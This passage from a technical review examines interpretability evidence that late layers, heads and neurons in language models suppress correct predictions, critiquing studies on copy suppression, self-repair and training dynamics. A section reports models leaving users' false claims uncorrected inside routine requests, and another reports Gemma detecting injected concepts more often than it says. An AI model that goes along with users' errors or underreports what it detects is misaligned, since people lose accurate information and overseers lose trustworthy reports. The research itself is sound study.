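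Wynn and colleagues wanted to prevent the errors rather than explain them. Their system stops at the first layer where the leading label's probability passes a threshold. If no layer passes it, the system answers without the examples. When the examples were false, stopping early beat the full model on most datasets over a wide range of thresholds. With some of these thresholds, the system lost at most 5 per cent of the accuracy gained from correct examples.

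This confirms that the later layers hurt performance on such prompts, but stopping early disables every late component at once, so it can't show which ones are responsible. The evidence for particular heads still comes from GPT-J.

### Letter counting and "negative circuits"

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) claim that models often count the letters in a word correctly internally, but that "negative circuits" in the last layers then suppress the right answer. This is a stronger claim, but the evidence for it is weaker. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to complete prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right about 33 per cent of the time, as they would be by guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its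 answers almost evenly.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the count from the state at the last token of the word. At most layers, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on words they hadn't seen in training. But the model has to answer at the last token of the prompt, and there the probes for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 per cent at every layer. Some of the information apparently never reached that token, which is a simpler explanation for part of the errors. It can't explain all of them if the probes came close to 80 per cent there, because the model itself was right only about a third of the time.

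A probe tested on new words can't rely on memorised answers, but it could still get some right by detecting word length, because words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one. Training and testing on words of equal length would control for this.

The case for suppression depends mainly on the logit lens. At each layer, Datta and colleagues measured

gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the correct count

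They averaged this gap over about 100 prompts, all of which the model had answered wrongly. The gap must therefore be positive at the output, where the wrong answer has a higher probability than the right one. If the lens gives both counts almost no probability in the early layers, as it often does, the gap starts near zero and has to rise somewhere. It will usually rise near the end of the network, where lens probabilities tend to climb. A model that had never worked out the count could produce the same curve.

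In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 points at the second-to-last layer's MLP block, 9 at the final layer's attention heads and 8 at its MLP block. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP block. The paper reports that Qwen's final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points, but that layer widened the gap by only 17. If the two figures are comparable, the layer must have also raised the probability of the correct count by 13 points rather than suppressing it. The researchers may have calculated the two figures differently.

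A fixed preference for "1" would also look like suppression on these prompts. Suppose the final MLP block adds 2 to the logit of "1" for every word. This would widen the gap between "1" and the correct count when that count is 2 or 3. It would help the correct answer when the count is 1, but Qwen gets those words right, so they aren't in the sample. The block would then be biased towards a common answer rather than suppressing the correct count. Plotting the logit of each count on all the prompts, including those Qwen answered correctly, would distinguish the two explanations.

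Activation patching gave better evidence, at least for one head. The researchers paired prompts with different correct counts, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". They copied one component's activation at a time from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. For most heads the effect was small or positive. For head 4 in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the effect was about −10 to −15 per cent, meaning the output moved away from the first prompt's answer. A fixed preference for "1" couldn't cause this, because the head's output would then be the same on both prompts.

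However, the average exaggerates rare effects because Datta and colleagues weighted each result by its own size when they combined prompt templates and token positions. If a head had an effect of −15 per cent in one case and none in nine others, the ordinary average would be −1.5 per cent, but the weighted average would be −15 per cent. They also patched only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the first prompt. The lens curves came from prompts that the model got wrong, and the head might behave differently on those.

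The study doesn't report that removing any component restored the right count, and its stated focus was identifying failures, not fixing them. A direct test would be to replace the output of head 4 with its average over many counting prompts and check whether accuracy rises above 33 per cent. Replacing the final MLP block's output in the same way would preserve a fixed preference for "1". If the model still answered "1" to everything, that preference would be a better explanation than a circuit that responds to the correct count.

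### A forbidden word

Rana studied a clearer reversal, in which a forbidden word's probability falls after about layer 25 of 28 when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct obeys the instruction not to use it. Rana split the word's logit into direct contributions, then patched the model's states to find where the instruction takes effect.

On prompts where the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80 per cent of the time, these were the contributions of the last layer, layer 27, to the forbidden word:

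| | MLP block | Attention heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| Model disobeyed | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

The paper describes this as a contest between attention, which pushes against the word, and the MLP, which pushes towards it. But even when the model followed the instruction, the layer as a whole raised the word's logit. The word's probability may still have fallen if other words' logits rose more. To find out, Rana would need the same figures for the word the model used instead.

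For the patching, Rana ran each prompt with and without the instruction. Rana then repeated the instructed run, replacing the last token's state after one chosen layer with the state from the run without the instruction. Replacing the state after any of layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than one percentage point. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the state after layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by 2 to 7 points, after layer 26 by 24 points, and after layer 27 by 38 points.

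Layer 27 is the last, so replacing its output reproduces the prediction made without the instruction, and the 38 points are the instruction's whole effect on these prompts. When the state after layer 25 comes from the run without the instruction, it contains no trace of the instruction, yet the last two layers still keep the word's probability at least 31 points lower than it would be without the instruction. The instruction can affect those layers only through attention to earlier tokens. Unless the mismatch between the state and the surrounding text caused the drop, most of the suppression must happen in layers 26 and 27 and begin with their attention heads.

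This agrees with the lens curve, which turns downwards at the same depth, and is good evidence that the reversal is more than an artefact of the lens. It doesn't identify a particular component. Replacing the output of one layer's attention heads changed the probability by at most 10 points, so both layers may contribute to the reversal, or later components may have compensated for the change (self-repair, covered in the next section). Rana didn't patch individual heads or MLP blocks.

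When the model had disobeyed, replacing the state after layer 24 lowered the word's probability by 15 percentage points. This suggests that the instruction had, on average, made the word more likely in these cases, perhaps because it mentions the word. But the patched sample overstates how often this happens, because it included equal numbers of failures from five bands of prompts, grouped by how likely the word was without the instruction. About 70 per cent of all failures were in the highest band, where the instruction usually lowered the probability, but not by enough. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of all failures.

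### Gates behind a default "no"

The studies above remove or replace heads, blocks and whole states. Macar and colleagues worked with smaller parts to investigate how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, detects an injected concept. They injected concept vectors at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The answer was yes in about 39 per cent of these trials, and never yes in trials without an injection.

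The researchers replaced the output of each later MLP block with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP block had the largest effect. That block was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it into a run without an injection. Removing whole layers of attention heads had little effect.

They then used transcoders to split the MLP blocks into features and selected the 200 that contributed most to "No" relative to "Yes", which they call gates. Many of the gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector. In ordinary text, many gates activate just before or within negative answers to questions.

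Other features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, reduce the activity of the gates. They are most common in the layers right after the injection, and each responds to particular kinds of injection. For example, one set responds to geological terms when the injected concept is granite. The model therefore seems to answer "no" by default, and an injection leads to "yes" by weakening the "no".

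The interventions had these effects:

| Intervention | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the layer 45 MLP block to its average without an injection | Detection | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| During an injection, set the gates to their activity without one | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Without an injection, set the gates to their activity during one | Detection | 0% | up to 25.1% |
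| During an injection, set the gates to their activity without one | Naming the concept when the answer starts with "yes" | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| During an injection, set the evidence carriers to their activity without one | Activity of the top-ranked gate, for six concepts | about 1,700–2,300 | about 3,800–5,950 |

The second intervention makes the gates more active instead of removing them, although the paper calls it "ablation". The third, which reduces gate activity, is closer to the removal test for competing circuits. The gates pass that test, because the model then sometimes reports an injection that never happened. The fourth suggests that the gates mainly control whether the model reports an injection, because the model could still often name the concept when the researchers wrote the "yes" for it.

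As in GPT-J, the competition seems to be between two answers. The researchers chose the gates by their effect on the difference between "Yes" and "No", so a gate could work entirely by raising "No". Removing the 200 features that contributed most to "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. Direct contributions identified both these features and the gates, but only the gates mattered for detection, so a large direct contribution is not enough to show that a feature matters.

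The role of the evidence carriers is less certain. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the top-ranked gate, but removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Macar and colleagues' explanation is that hundreds of thousands of carriers each add a little evidence, so no small group is essential. That is plausible, but having so many carriers also makes their role harder to test.

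The gate pattern was much weaker in the version of Gemma that hadn't gone through post-training, so the default "no" comes largely from post-training. Removing a direction associated with refusals also made the model report injections more often. The researchers also trained a single vector and added it to the model's state at all times. It raised detection of concepts they hadn't used in training by about 75 percentage points, without causing false reports. They conclude that the model can detect more than it normally reports. However, the training answers included "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the vector could have taught the model some of this.

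Gemma's gates act from layer 45 of 62 onwards. They don't by themselves explain why "yes" stayed high until about layer 60 of 64 in Qwen, though some of them are in Gemma's last layers.

### Corrections withheld from the middle layers onwards

A model can also fail to use information it has learned without any sign of opposition near the output. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correct users' mistakes. In one of its 300 prompts, the user asks for a summary of Einstein's acceptance speech for his Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won the prize for other work. The researchers presented each false claim alone and then inside a routine request that included some background, a required format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments.

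Eight models corrected 80 to 99 per cent of the claims when the claims appeared alone. When the claims appeared inside a request, the models did not correct 19 to 90 per cent of those they had corrected alone. Some of this may be because the models were following the request's instruction not to comment.

Chen and colleagues examined 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a request. At the tokens of the false claim, the model's internal states in the two conditions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the wording, had a correlation of 0.96 between conditions. The researchers infer that the model detects the error in both conditions and that its failure to mention the error arises later.

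I don't think these measurements establish that the model detected the error. The same words often produce similar states in two contexts, and some sentences are less predictable than others whether or not they are true. The measurements lack a comparison with a true version of each claim. If the model assigned lower probability to the false version than to the true one, and the gap were the same size in both conditions, we could conclude that it had detected the error. The model's corrections of these claims when they appeared alone are better evidence that it contained the relevant information.

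At the last token, the states from the two conditions overlapped in layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer in layers 27 to 31. The researchers interpret the separation as the point where the model chooses between correcting and complying. But in this comparison, every corrected claim appeared alone and every accepted claim appeared inside a request, so the separation could reflect the extra text in the prompt. Qwen corrected about half of the claims inside requests, so comparing those with the ones it accepted would avoid this problem.

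The researchers also averaged the difference between the last-token states in the two conditions and added this direction while the model wrote its response. The effect was greatest at layer 11, where the share of the 134 claims that Qwen corrected rose from 0 to 58.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding this direction led to corrections in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction. Telling the model to check facts instead led to corrections in 20.5 per cent.

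These results make it unlikely that a late component had to be removed before the model could correct the user. But the direction might not be specific to corrections. It was calculated from prompts with and without a surrounding request, so adding it could make the model treat the claim as if it had appeared alone. Adding it also reduced Qwen's score on a general reasoning test from 77.6 to 61.0 per cent, which suggests that it changed much more than the model's willingness to correct the user.

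The response could still change after the middle layers. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added the model's own representation of the false claim to the state at the last layer, and Qwen then corrected 32.8 per cent of the claims. They added it each time the model generated a token. This was too late to affect most of the network's processing of that token, but it could change which word came next, and the rest of the response would then depend on that word.

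## Evidence from attention heads and neurons that lower a prediction

The five heads in GPT-J that copied false labels probably made the correct label less likely by promoting a wrong one. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, researchers have found heads that lower a word's score directly, and for one of them they have worked out when it acts and what it writes. The model is tiny by current standards, but few cases of opposition inside a language model are understood in as much detail.

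### Two heads that lower the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which one can find by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

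Some heads in GPT-2 small detect that "John" occurs twice. Later heads use this information to shift the attention of three "name movers", in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), from "John" to "Mary". The name movers then copy "Mary" into the state at the last token, which raises the logit for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output in the original run with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. They did this only along the paths that lead to the logits without passing through other heads, so the change couldn't affect what those heads computed. The lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank when they did this to a name mover, but grew when they did it to head 7 in layer 10 or head 10 in layer 11.

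The researchers call these two heads negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted words more than 95 per cent of the time. When the sign of the output was reversed, the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the time for the negative heads, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. The negative heads therefore lower the name itself and don't merely raise a rival. The experiments on GPT-J and Gemma did not distinguish between these two effects.

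GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary" because the negative heads reduce that name's lead but don't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads may make the model's predictions less confident, which would lower its loss when it is wrong.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 7 in layer 10 does much the same thing in ordinary text. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and":

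1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", the head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The researchers found cases like these in a large sample of web text:

| Text so far | Word the head lowers | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | Adobe | passwords |
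| "…tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | Beijing | Northeastern |
| "…successfully stopped cocaine and" | cocaine | alcohol |

They then tested the second and third steps using the head's weights. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a state that predicts a given token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.7 per cent, when the head attends only to a given token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The exceptions are often words like "of" and "the", which can recur anywhere.

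The head also lowers predictions for closely related forms of the earlier word. After a passage about "prisons" it may lower "prison", and after "Wrap" it may lower "wrapping". A researcher who tracks only one spelling could therefore miss part of the effect.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this rule explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of it. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the same token, and replaced the rest with averages. They then compared two changes in the model's predictions, both measured by KL divergence:

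effect explained = 1 − (change with the stripped-down head) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9 per cent. If removing the head's direct effect changed the predictions by 0.100 bits, using the stripped-down version would change them by only about 0.023 bits.

This strongly supports the rule, but the exact figure depends on the measure. When the researchers measured the size of the change in prediction error on each token, the rule explained only 45 per cent. The same procedure recovered more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 76.9 per cent figure. Still, the head they studied scored highest.

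The rule is also less complete about when the head attends to a word. A stricter version, which calculated attention only from how strongly each word was predicted, explained 25 per cent. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61 per cent. Something else in the state also affects the head's attention, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what.

### A fall that depends on the rise

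Copy suppression lowers a word's logit in response to an earlier rise. Suppose the head subtracts a third of the logit that a word from earlier in the text has built up. A word that reaches 6 then falls to 4, one that reaches 3 falls to 2, and one that never rises doesn't fall. The real head is less regular, but its effect also depends on an earlier rise.

Copy suppression lowers a word that earlier components have already made likely. This distinguishes it from a component that subtracts the same amount on every text, and from the heads in GELU-4L that erased another head's output whether or not the affected word was a plausible answer. If copy suppression causes a reversal, the word must have appeared earlier in the text, perhaps in a slightly different form, and removing the components that raised it should also remove most of the later subtraction.

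The second condition matters for Rana's experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to avoid a forbidden word. An instruction not to say "Paris" puts "Paris" in the prompt. If Qwen has a copy suppression head, the head could attend to the word in the instruction and lower its logit, even if the prompt didn't forbid the word. The control prompts without the instruction don't rule this out, because removing the instruction also removed that mention of the word. A better control would mention "Paris" without forbidding it. If the probability of "Paris" still fell in the last two layers, at least part of the reversal would not come from obeying the instruction.

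Copy suppression would also shrink differences between prompts. If "yes" reaches a logit of 9 with an injected concept and 3 without one, subtracting a third of each leaves 6 and 2, so the gap falls from 6 to 4. In the larger Qwen model, the gap between injected and uninjected runs also shrank in the last layers, but by far more than a third. "Yes" also ended up below "no", whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small usually left "Mary" ahead. Copy suppression of this strength would not be enough to explain the Qwen result.

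### Why a model would learn this

During training, a language model's loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising the probability of one token from 98 to 99 per cent reduces the loss by about 0.01 if that token comes next, but increases it by 0.69 if the next token is one whose probability fell from 2 to 1 per cent. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the favoured token is right more than about 98.5 per cent of the time.

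Words that have appeared once are more likely to appear again, so copying them is often a good guess. But if many heads copy the same word, their combined output may be too confident. A later head that lowers the copied word's score can reduce the model's average loss, even though it makes some correct predictions, such as "Mary", worse.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 makes the model's predictions less certain and reduces its overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. This fits the explanation, but the researchers say their theories of why the head forms are speculative. Lower overconfidence could be a side effect. Another theory is that the head corrects for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which may make the model too likely to repeat the current token. This can't be the only reason, since they also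 found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

The head's benefit also shows up only on average. On individual tokens, it was harmful almost as often as it was helpful, and the researchers found the same for most late heads. A few examples of a component lowering the right answer are therefore poor evidence that its function is to suppress that answer.

### Neurons that lower words or confidence

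Neurons in the MLP blocks can also lower a prediction. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by multiplying the vector each one writes by the unembedding matrix, which gives its effect on every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise a small set of related tokens, while suppression neurons lower such a set. In both types, the distribution of effects has high kurtosis, meaning that a few effects are much larger than the rest, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. A third type, partition neurons, raises one large group of tokens and lowers another.

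Lad and colleagues counted these neurons in 11 models. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network, peaked at about 85 per cent of the depth, and then became rarer than suppression neurons in the last few layers. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25 per cent were suppression neurons. It therefore seems normal for late layers to lower the scores of particular words.

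These counts come from the weights alone, so they can't show when a neuron is active or whether it responds to the word it lowers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model runs the same block of layers several times, the counts for that block are the same on every pass, even if the neurons do different things. In most of the looped models in that study, prediction and suppression neurons were mainly in the closing layers, which run only once.

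A neuron that reads a direction and writes against it would be closer to copy suppression, because what it subtracts would depend on what was already in the stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found such "depletion" neurons in later layers of models with gated MLP blocks, a newer design than GPT-2's. The paper offers only a hypothesis about their role and leaves ablation experiments to future work.

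Other neurons lower confidence without targeting any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. In GPT-2 small, only about a dozen of the state's 768 dimensions have this property. The vectors barely affect the logits directly, but they increase the normalisation scale, which shrinks all the logits together.

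To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. Direct logit attribution usually treats the scale as constant, so it would miss these neurons.

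One of these neurons is particularly active when text repeats itself. The researchers gave passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, to GPT-2 Small. The model became very confident during the second copy, and capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent. Disabling the heads that detect repetition also made the neuron much less active. In ordinary text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced that confidence.

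Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, the largest being LLaMA-2 7B. They also found "token frequency neurons", which shift predictions towards or away from common words. One in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to actual word frequencies, because the model otherwise overpredicts common words. A neuron like this could lower "yes" on a prompt about injected thoughts just because "yes" is common. Plotting equally common words on the same prompt would help rule this out.

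### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally contribute little, started copying "Mary" in their place. The negative heads also subtracted less, since they had less of a prediction to oppose.

The following figures are invented, but they show how this can happen:

| Contribution to the lead of "Mary" | Normal run | Name movers removed, nothing else changes | Name movers removed, later heads respond |
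|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Backup heads | 0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.3 |

Removing heads that contribute 5.0 lowers the total by only 0.2, so the later heads have made up for 4.8. The negative heads account for 1.8 of this, or 37.5 per cent. In the real model, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair to the two negative heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to a name when the name movers are not already promoting it.

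Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. It also reports that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely word. Lad and colleagues cite this paper and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) as evidence that models have parallel paths to the same prediction.

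Self-repair can make opposition look weaker than it is. Suppose that earlier layers raise "yes" to 5, and two heads in successive layers each subtract 40 per cent of what they receive. The score falls from 5 to 3 and then to 1.8. This is what different removals would show:

| Heads removed | Final score of "yes" | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | – |
| First only | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Second only | 3.0 | 1.2 |
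| Both | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The first head subtracts 2 in a normal run, but removing it raises the output by only 1.2 because the second head then subtracts 2 instead of its normal 1.2. The effects of removing each head alone add up to 2.4, less than the 3.2 that the heads subtract together. Measuring direct contributions after removing the first head would also attribute all the subtraction to the second head.

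McDougall and colleagues found that removing the negative head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small often causes the negative head in layer 11 to take over, because the word that the layer 10 head would have made less likely is still strongly predicted.

A small effect from removing one head therefore doesn't rule out strong opposition. Researchers can freeze the later components to measure the head's direct effect, and can remove suspected heads together. Compensation between layers could matter for the forbidden word in Qwen, where replacing one layer's attention output at a time had only a modest effect. Replacing the attention outputs of both final layers at once would show whether each had been compensating for the other.

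### Copying comes first in training

If some heads learn to oppose copying because copying causes errors, copying should appear first in training. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing this with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used checkpoints to study the Mary and John task in three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

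All three models preferred "John", the repeated name, for a period early in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two names, even as the model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text. The same dip occurred in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

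To find out whether copying caused the dip, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to harm the answer, using separate prompts from those in the final test. At the low point, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models respectively. They then changed the name that the heads read at the first mention of "John", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, which shows that they were copying the name's identity.

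The researchers also identified the head that most helped each fully trained model to prefer "Mary". In the smallest model, this head puts 93 per cent of its attention on the second "John" and strongly lowers the prediction of that name. When accuracy was at its low point during training, the head put less than 1 per cent of its attention there and hardly lowered the prediction. A thousand training steps later, as accuracy recovered, that share had risen to 85 per cent.

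Finally, they copied that one head's weights from the fully trained model into the model at its low point:

| Model | "Mary" minus "John" before | After | Share of the gap to the trained model closed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

This is better evidence than timing alone, since many parts of a model change in the same thousand steps. It shows that what this head learns is enough to reverse the early preference on most prompts. But replacing the head's output with an average in the trained models left accuracy between 78 and 99 per cent, so the head isn't solely responsible for the final behaviour.

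Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, these heads lower the prediction of the wrong name, which supports the model's final answer. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether the heads act only when earlier layers predict "John", so it is unclear whether the heads follow the full copy suppression rule. Part of the heads' effect could come from steering other heads away from "John", as some heads in GPT-2 small do.

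Copying also developed before suppression in two GPT-2 models trained by other researchers. Early in training, information about the repeated name was harmful, and the head that would later do the suppressing was still inactive. In OLMo-1B, information at the second "John" was slightly harmful early in training and essential later, but the researchers didn't identify the heads. They also can't say why copying develops first. Suppression might be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order might depend on the training data.

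### Opposition in larger models

McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium but didn't work out the mechanism in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found opposition in newer models, though between whole layers. It compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions (average cosine similarity about −0.2), but layers further apart did not.

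To test whether each layer responds to the one before it, the researchers changed how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer received. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling that output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which may be another form of self-repair.

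When two layers oppose each other, the second cancels only some of what the first wrote. For 50 pairs of opposing layers, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer would respond to small changes along the directions that the first had written most strongly. The second layer cancelled the change almost completely along many of these directions, but increased it by about half along others. They suggest, but didn't test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

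This opposition resembles copy suppression in that the subtraction depends on what came before, but it is probably a different mechanism. It was absent from GPT-2, where copy suppression is clearest, and MLP blocks seem to do most of the subtracting. It is also strongest in the first two thirds of the network and acts within one layer. If one layer added a concept and the next subtracted it, the trajectory would show a brief spike, whereas the "yes" reading in Qwen stayed high for several layers and fell at the very end.
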